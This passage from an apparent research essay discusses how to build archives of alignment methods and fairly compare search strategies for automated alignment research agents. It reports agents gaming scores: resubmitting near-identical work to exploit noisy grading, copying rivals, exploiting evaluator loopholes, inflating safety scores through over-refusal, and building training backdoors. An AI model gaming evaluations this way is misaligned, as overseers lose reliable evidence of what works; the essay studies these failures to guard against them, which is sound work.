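Improvements may also have been easier to find in the later study. Researchers have published many fixes for jailbreaks, and if most sensible variations on them help, a narrow search will do about as well as a broad one. Zou and colleagues offered the same explanation for the success of their greedy agent. The rapid early gains fit this explanation, but the poor results of the human ideas don't, since seven proposals from experienced researchers should have done better than 10 per cent if good methods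 were common.

Whether the seeds are specific or vague may matter as much as any of these. In development runs, Wen and colleagues also saw specific ideas do worse than vague directions. Claude wrote those ideas and people wrote the ones in the later study, but in both cases the agent began by building somebody else's method. A vague direction leaves the agent free to find a good method within an area, so it has less reason to leave that area.

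That would also explain why only the earlier team stayed varied, which I think is the most important row of the table. In one study, a team that stayed varied beat a team that did not. In the other, all the teams became narrow almost immediately, and they tied. Together, these results could mean that lasting variety helps, or that it makes no difference and the varied team was lucky.

### Pressure that lasts

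Neither study tested a harness that keeps a team's ideas diverse throughout the run. In both, agents freely chose what to build on, and no rule reserved attempts for neglected families of ideas.

The week-long runs suggest where such a rule might help. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method appeared 80 hours before the end, and the next 112 submissions produced nothing better. Zou and colleagues' harness would have opened new branches after 50 attempts without progress, leaving 62 submissions to explore them. The model may have had little room left to improve without refusing more harmless requests. But the ordinary search was no longer producing improvements by then, so trying something different would have sacrificed almost no progress.

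## Designing an archive of alignment methods, and a fair test of it

Neither AAR study used an archive, so nobody knows whether one would have helped. The first step in building one is choosing a descriptor, which determines which methods compete with each other. A designer could sort methods by family, by the pattern of their effects across benchmarks, by their side effects, or by features that a neural network learns from the results. These descriptors differ in the resources needed to measure them, in how easily an agent could fake a difference, and in whether they separate methods that fail for different reasons.

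### Sorting by method family

Family is the easiest descriptor to measure, because a language model can label a method from its write-up before any training starts. But the labels don't separate methods as cleanly as a grid needs. Chen and colleagues classed 56 per cent of their agents' methods as imitation, 28 per cent as preference optimization and 14 per cent as self-distillation, but most methods combined several techniques. 63 per cent also had a component that kept the model close to its original behaviour, and 24 per cent used activation steering. A method that distils from a steered copy of the model could count as either distillation or steering, so an agent given credit for filling an empty cell could choose whichever label was vacant.

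To prevent this, the harness should label the code instead of the description. Chen and colleagues use a monitor that compares the two and rejects the method if the code does something materially different. Choi and colleagues instead rewrite the description to fit the code, and the score then counts for the corrected idea. Relabelling suits an archive better, because the result is still evidence about the method that the agent actually ran. But neither check would catch an agent that adds a trivial amount of steering and describes it accurately.

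A method's family is also a poor predictor of why it fails. Two preference methods for reducing sycophancy might fail for opposite reasons, one because the model learned to contradict everyone and the other because it learned to resist pushback only when it is phrased as "Are you sure?". Because they belong to the same family, they would share a cell, and the archive would drop one.

### Sorting by the pattern across benchmarks

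The evaluator already reports a result for each benchmark, so a descriptor based on the pattern costs nothing extra. The sycophancy runs show what it could detect. One benchmark tests whether the model's feedback on a text depends on what the user thinks of it, and another uses posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. Chen and colleagues report these results for the best method from each run:

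| What the agents could use | Headroom closed, feedback (%) | Headroom closed, personal conduct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of public data | 41.0 | 1.5 |
| Plain imitation of any permitted data | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| Imitation plus distillation | 61.9 | 12.9 |
| Any type of training | 67.7 | 33.3 |

Plain imitation made the model's feedback more honest but hardly changed how it judged people's conduct. A descriptor that recorded the ratio between these two results would separate these methods from the unrestricted winner and show an agent where each method needs work.

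The parts of a score can also reveal damage that the total hides. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes an agent that tried to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts wildfires. Its two best versions scored 0.6774 and 0.6767 overall, a difference within the noise. But the higher-scoring version lowered the score for boreal forests by 0.086, while the other lowered it by only 0.004. A separate program, which used a language model as a judge, looked at the regional results and rejected the top scorer. This is one clear case, and Srinivasan and Paragiri don't estimate how often it happens. An archive sorted by region might have kept both versions, but somebody would still have had to check the regional scores to choose the right one.

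An agent could game this descriptor by making a method worse. If it removed the training examples that helped with one benchmark, the method would have a new pattern and might fill an empty cell. Noise can also put a method in the wrong cell. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a faulty sensor that records a four-legged walk as a three-legged one. The misplaced walk then displaces every true three-legged walk, because none is as fast.

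### Sorting by side effects

Many methods raise a safety score by making the model less useful, most often by making it refuse more. In the week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, 69 of the 73 rejected submissions failed the check for over-refusal. In the run on the 72-billion-parameter model, 84 of 90 did, and the four highest raw scores came from models that had also got worse at arithmetic. Side effects can therefore be used to distinguish methods that work by refusing from those that work in some other way, but not to tell apart the ways a method can fail without side effects.

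The measurement takes little extra work if an audit is part of the score. Chen and colleagues had the judge rate over-refusal on the same conversations it already read, and the three capability tests took only minutes per method. Precision is more of a problem. The accepted winners of both runs barely passed the over-refusal check, and either could easily have failed it in a second audit.

An agent could fill several cells with one method by varying the method's strength. For example, mixing the trained weights with the original ones weakens both the benefit and the side effects, so three mixtures could occupy the low, medium and high levels and look like three solutions. The harness would have to compare the code and count such mixtures as one method.

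### Learned descriptors

A designer who doesn't know which differences matter can use a neural network to find them. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) describes AURORA, a method that compresses recordings from each robot's sensors into a few numbers and uses these as the descriptor. AURORA recomputes the descriptor of every stored solution after each update of the network (*Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, 2022). For alignment methods, the recordings could be each trained model's answers to a fixed set of conversations.

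Such a network learns whatever varies most, which may not be what matters. An agent could train its model to answer in bullet points, and the model would look new. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, try to fix this by asking a person, or another model, which of two solutions is more like a third. The network then learns to place similar solutions close together by lowering

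$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\bigr)$$

where $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the positions of the three solutions, $D$ is distance, $m$ is a margin, and the judge has said that the first solution is more like the second than the third. If $m$ is 1 and the distances are 2 and 2.5, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the third solution is at least 1 unit further away than the second.

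The evidence on how well learned descriptors work is mixed. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) found only a very small loss of performance when AURORA replaced hand-chosen descriptors. Ding and colleagues found a large loss on a robot arm, where the QD-score was 74.8 with a hand-chosen descriptor and 53.0 with the best version of AURORA. Using similarity judgements raised the score to 72.5. But a program derived those judgements from the arm's true position, and a person judging how similar two sycophancy fixes are would be less reliable.

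A learned descriptor could separate methods by how they fail, if the recorded conversations include situations where they fail. But similarity judgements don't solve the shortage of examples. In a run with 150 methods, a judge could make about 1.65 million comparisons, all among the same 150 models, and far fewer models are available for the archive's first decisions.

Family and side effects are the most practical pair of descriptors for a first attempt. The harness can measure both from the start, and together they catch some differences that either alone would miss. The harness should also save the benchmark patterns and the models' answers, so that people can later sort the same methods by another descriptor without retraining anything.

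### An illustration with 24 cells

Suppose a team uses the eight families from the seeding experiment and three levels of side effects: none detected, some but within the limits, and over the limits. This gives 24 cells, with an average of 6.25 methods per cell if 150 methods are scored. Nobody should deploy the methods in the last level, but an agent that knows how to reduce the side effects can still use them as parents.

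The average is a good guide only if the methods spread evenly across the cells, which they would not do by themselves. In the second half of the seeding experiment, about ten of every eleven proposals came from one family. If that held for a whole run, about 136 methods would compete for three cells, or about 45 per cell, and the other 21 cells would share 14 methods. An archive that draws parents from every filled cell should spread the methods more evenly, but only if the agents follow their instructions. An agent that receives a weak steering method could turn it into the preference method that the other agents are using.

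Even six methods per cell is very few, because the first fills the cell and only the other five can improve on it. A coarser grid would help. For example, four families and two levels of side effects would give eight cells, with about 19 methods in each. But the designer would then have to decide which families to merge without knowing which differences matter.

### Lucky scores

The best of several noisy scores is usually too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. When the models compared versions on 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

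We can roughly estimate the noise in an AAR run. The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used have about 200 test examples on average. If a model's score rises from 40 to 70 per cent on such a benchmark, the standard error of the second score is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/200}$, or 3.2 points. The headroom was 60 points, so the error in the percentage of headroom closed is 5.4 points. With three benchmarks and similar results on each, the error in the geometric mean is $5.4/\sqrt{3}$, or about 3 points. Random variation in training adds to this error. Because all methods answer the same questions, less of the sampling error affects comparisons between them.

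If all the methods are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected excess of the best score depends only on the noise and the number of methods:

| Equally good methods | Excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Excess with 3 points of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 45 | 2.2 | 7 |
| 150 | 2.6 | 8 |

Real methods are not equally good, which makes the excess smaller. In the model that Hu and Tang use, it is

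$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}\,\kappa_K$$

where $e$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $s$ is that of the methods' true quality, and $\kappa_K$ is the figure from the second column for $K$ methods. With 3 points of noise and 3 points of true variation, the best of six is 2.7 points too high instead of 3.8.

This problem is smaller within each cell of an archive than at the top of a leaderboard, because fewer methods compete for each place. But an archive also biases comparisons between cells. If one cell has had 45 attempts and another only one, the first cell's stored score will be about 7 points higher even when all 46 methods are equally good. Anyone who picks the method with the highest stored score will therefore tend to pick from the cell with the most attempts.

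MAP-Elites also tends to keep methods that got lucky scores. Suppose that methods A and B fall in the same cell. Method A would close 20 per cent of the headroom on average but happens to score 28, while method B would close 25 per cent and scores 26. MAP-Elites keeps A and discards B, and every later method in that cell has to beat 28. The harness will keep using A as a parent, although B was better. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) reports that this problem left MAP-Elites with a worse archive on a simulated walking task than a program that generated every solution at random, which became clear when each stored solution was tested 512 more times.

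### Testing stored methods again

A second test of A might give 19, which would bring its average down to 23.5, below B's score. The retest only helps if the archive still has B. Flageat and colleagues therefore propose keeping up to eight solutions per cell and spending a quarter of all evaluations on retests, mostly of the highest-ranked solutions. Their method removes a solution from the archive, tests it again and puts it back where it now belongs based on its average results. On standard test problems with noise, the method did at least as well as the best earlier method for each problem.

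In an AAR run, a quarter of the budget would cover about 38 retests, leaving enough for 112 new methods, or fewer than five per cell. Some retests could take much less compute than a new method, because a saved model can be given new questions without any training. This would show whether the old questions happened to suit the model, but checking whether the training run was lucky would require training the model again with another random seed.

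Testing every new solution several times before admitting it to the archive can backfire. Flageat and Cully found that this produced less varied archives on some tasks and, with the smallest budget, did worse than plain MAP-Elites. They suspect that it excludes promising solutions that don't yet work reliably. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (Flageat and Cully, 2020) describes an alternative that needs fewer tests. It keeps several similar solutions in each cell and uses them to estimate one another's performance. This method needs a steady supply of similar solutions, which six attempts per cell would not provide.

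Better handling of noise can make the reported gain more accurate, but it may not lead to better methods. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a change, and none reliably beat keeping whatever scored higher. They also found that testing the first and last versions on 64 questions reserved for this purpose removed the average bias from the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

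### Several ways to game one score

Retests don't help when the score measures the wrong thing, because a method that exploits a benchmark will do so every time. An archive can make this worse. Suppose a team scores jailbreak fixes by how often the model refuses. One method makes the model refuse all fiction, another makes it refuse nearly everything, and a third teaches it a stock phrase that the grader counts as a refusal. A greedy search would probably settle on one of these. An archive could keep all three in different cells, each displacing a genuine fix that scored lower. Because the three methods work in different ways, their high scores could look like independent evidence that the problem is solved.

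Something close to the first part of this example happened when Chen and colleagues had teams work on a single jailbreak benchmark. On one benchmark, the methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 80.1 per cent of the headroom, while those that passed closed 28.6 per cent. One trained model answered only 6 per cent of harmless requests. Sorting by side effects would have confined such methods to their own cells, where they could not displace the methods that passed, but this only works for side effects that someone has thought to measure.

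Broader search also finds more exploits. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three program-search strategies 40 times each on several tasks. One task was to schedule 100 database transactions quickly, but the evaluator didn't check that all of them were scheduled. In two of its 40 runs, one strategy found a program that scheduled only one transaction and scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. A second strategy's best program left out about 45 transactions in one of three workloads, and the third's left out none. If one run in 20 finds such an exploit, a team that does seven runs has a 30 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

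People can look for exploits by inspecting what the agents did, but this is hard even without an archive. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact runs groups of four to six Claude agents that submit a couple of hundred findings in about 16 hours. In one run, the agents had to teach a model invented concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The team then read copies of the agents' conversations from the middle of the run, in which it had asked each agent what it was working on. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had decided that the score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions, hoping that one would score well by chance.

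In another run, a language model graded a blog post, and after about 150 submissions the content had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the grades were noisy, so they kept resubmitting the same text. An archive would put all these copies in one cell and keep whichever got the highest grade by luck. The harness should therefore treat a resubmission as a retest of the same method and average the scores, which would remove the reward for resubmitting.

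In Arcadia Impact's most successful run, the agents had to give a model a backdoor that would survive later training. Their first attempts already got the highest possible score, so the score stopped being useful. The agents responded by devising harder tests and found a method that passed them. The team had not expected this, so it repeated the run, with much the same result. However, the agents' descriptions of their work became harder to understand as the run went on. This is a problem for an archive sorted by method family, because a model that labels methods from such descriptions will probably make more mistakes late in a run, when the archive's contents matter most.

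An archive also needs more checking than a leaderboard, which has only one winner to audit. If each audit takes 100 conversations, as in one of the experiments by Chen and colleagues, auditing an archive with 24 filled cells takes 2,400. A team could audit a few cells chosen for their differences, but it should not treat the unaudited ones as working methods.

### Is a spare method worth having?

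The best argument for keeping several kinds of method is that the one that works best now may fail on the next model. Robots with a repertoire of gaits could recover from damage by changing gait, and a developer with a repertoire of methods might similarly be able to switch. How much this helps depends on whether the methods fail under the same conditions, since if they all did, having more of them would add nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same point about using several protections at once, after comparing seven alignment techniques with seven ways they can fail.

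Suppose that each of two methods has a probability $p$ of failing on a new model, and that the correlation between their failures is $\rho$. The probability that both fail is

$$P = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each method has a probability $p$ = 0.3 of failing and the failures are independent, adding a spare cuts the risk of being left with no working method from 30 to 9 per cent. If the correlation between failures is 0.8, the risk is still 26 per cent. Failures of two methods from different families may well be highly correlated, especially if both methods train on the model's own answers, as 74 per cent of the methods that Chen and colleagues collected did. A model that gives poor answers to start with would undermine all such methods, whatever their training objective.

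There is little direct evidence that alignment research needs spare methods, since the leading methods in both AAR studies carried over to new tasks or larger models. A method did fail in the production test on Claude Sonnet 4, but it was the only one the researchers tried, so nobody knows whether a spare would have worked.

Keeping spare methods is worthwhile only if trying them is better than searching again. Each AAR method is a program that anyone can run on another model, so trying 24 stored methods at half an hour each would take 12 hours on one graphics processor. A new search would take 75 hours of training for 150 methods, plus about $1,000 for the agents. For a small model, the archive would therefore save little. It would be more useful for faults that appear only when a model works on its own for days, because each evaluation may then take so long that running another 150 would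 be impractical. But filling the archive would require the same slow evaluations, unless methods found on small models transfer.

Finally, a spare method is only useful if somebody notices that the first one has failed. A team that judges both by the same flawed benchmark won't know when to switch.

### Five searches with the same budget

A fair test would give each search strategy the same agents, literature survey, evaluator and number of attempts, and change only how the harness chooses what to build on. These five strategies would separate the main explanations:

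| Strategy | What the next method builds on | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | The best method so far | The simplest rule |
| Greedy with random revisiting | The best method four times in five, otherwise any earlier one | Tests whether some randomness is enough |
| Diverse seeding | A different vague direction for each agent at first, then the best method so far | Tests whether variety at the start is enough |
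| MAP-Elites | The method stored in a randomly chosen cell | Tests an archive |
| Lexicase | The winner on the benchmarks, taken in random order | Tests whether separate scores are enough |

If MAP-Elites beat only the greedy search, an archive would not be worth building, since random revisiting is much easier to set up. A tie with lexicase, which did so well in the mazes, would suggest that the benefit comes from using the benchmark scores separately.

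The MAP-Elites grid has to supply the parent, which OpenEvolve's grid does not do as Gupta and colleagues describe it. Every agent should see one parent with its code and training logs, but not the leaderboard. Otherwise agents in all five groups could copy the top method. Hiding the leaderboard may lower every group's scores, since the sycophancy team did worse without its forum, but it would lower them equally. Retests should count towards the 150 attempts in every group.

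The harness should also check whether the agents build on the parents they receive. If most of the agents in the MAP-Elites group rewrote their parents into the most popular kind of method, a poor result would be weak evidence against archives.

The winner can also depend on when the comparison stops. On one of the tasks that Oved and colleagues used, the strategy that ranked last with a single run ranked first when they took the best of 40 runs. They recommend saving every score, so that others can later work out how the strategies would have ranked with fewer attempts or more runs. For the AAR test, this would mean reporting results after 50, 100 and 150 attempts, without any extra runs.

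### Judging the results

Each run should choose one method by a rule fixed in advance, such as the best of its top five on a benchmark that the agents have never seen. Judging runs by their highest benchmark score would reward luck and exploits. An audit that plays no part in the choice should then test the resulting model for both the original fault and side effects. This audit needs many conversations. With 100 per method, the audits by Chen and colleagues had a margin of error of about 0.6 on a ten-point scale, more than the difference between the winner and the middling method for deception. About 400 conversations per method would halve the margin.

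A separate measure could test the repertoires. Each run would submit five methods for a small trial on a new model, and its result would be the best of the five. The greedy runs should also submit five, chosen from different families where possible, much as Mouret and Clune did for the algorithms they compared with MAP-Elites.

The harness can record every method's parent, so the team can check whether the winning methods descend from ones that a greedy search would have ignored. This would help explain any difference. Such an ancestor should have scored below the leader at the time by more than the noise, because otherwise it may have ranked lower only by bad luck. For the few clearest cases, the team could rerun the search without the ancestor to see whether it was needed.

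### How many runs, and what they would cost

The number of runs depends on how large a difference the test should detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the standard approximation is

$$n = \frac{16}{d^2}$$

runs per group, where $d$ is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of results within a group. Seven runs per condition, as in the seeding experiment, can reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 6 points of headroom, a strategy would have to be 9 points better to show up.

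Chen and colleagues put the cost of an AAR at about $4 per hour, so a team of five running for the full 48 hours (240 agent-hours) costs about $960.

| Difference to detect, in standard deviations | Runs per strategy | Runs for five strategies | Cost of the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 35 | $33,600 |
| 1.0 | 16 | 80 | $76,800 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 125 | $120,000 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 320 | $307,200 |

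These figures leave out the graphics processors. At half an hour per method, training takes 6,000 hours for 80 runs of 150 methods, plus time for the benchmarks and audits. The figures also assume that the team names one main comparison in advance. If it compared each of the other four strategies with greedy search and corrected for the four comparisons, it would need about 22 runs per strategy instead of 16 to detect a difference of one standard deviation.

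The most informative single comparison is probably MAP-Elites against greedy search with random revisiting. With 16 runs of each, the agents would cost about $31,000. The team could divide the runs between two faults, such as jailbreaks, where researchers have already published many fixes, and sycophancy, where most of the progress came from one kind of training. Eight runs per strategy on each fault would be too few to show reliably whether an archive helps more on one than on the other, but the combined result would depend less on the peculiarities of a single fault. If MAP-Elites did better, the team could add the other three strategies later.
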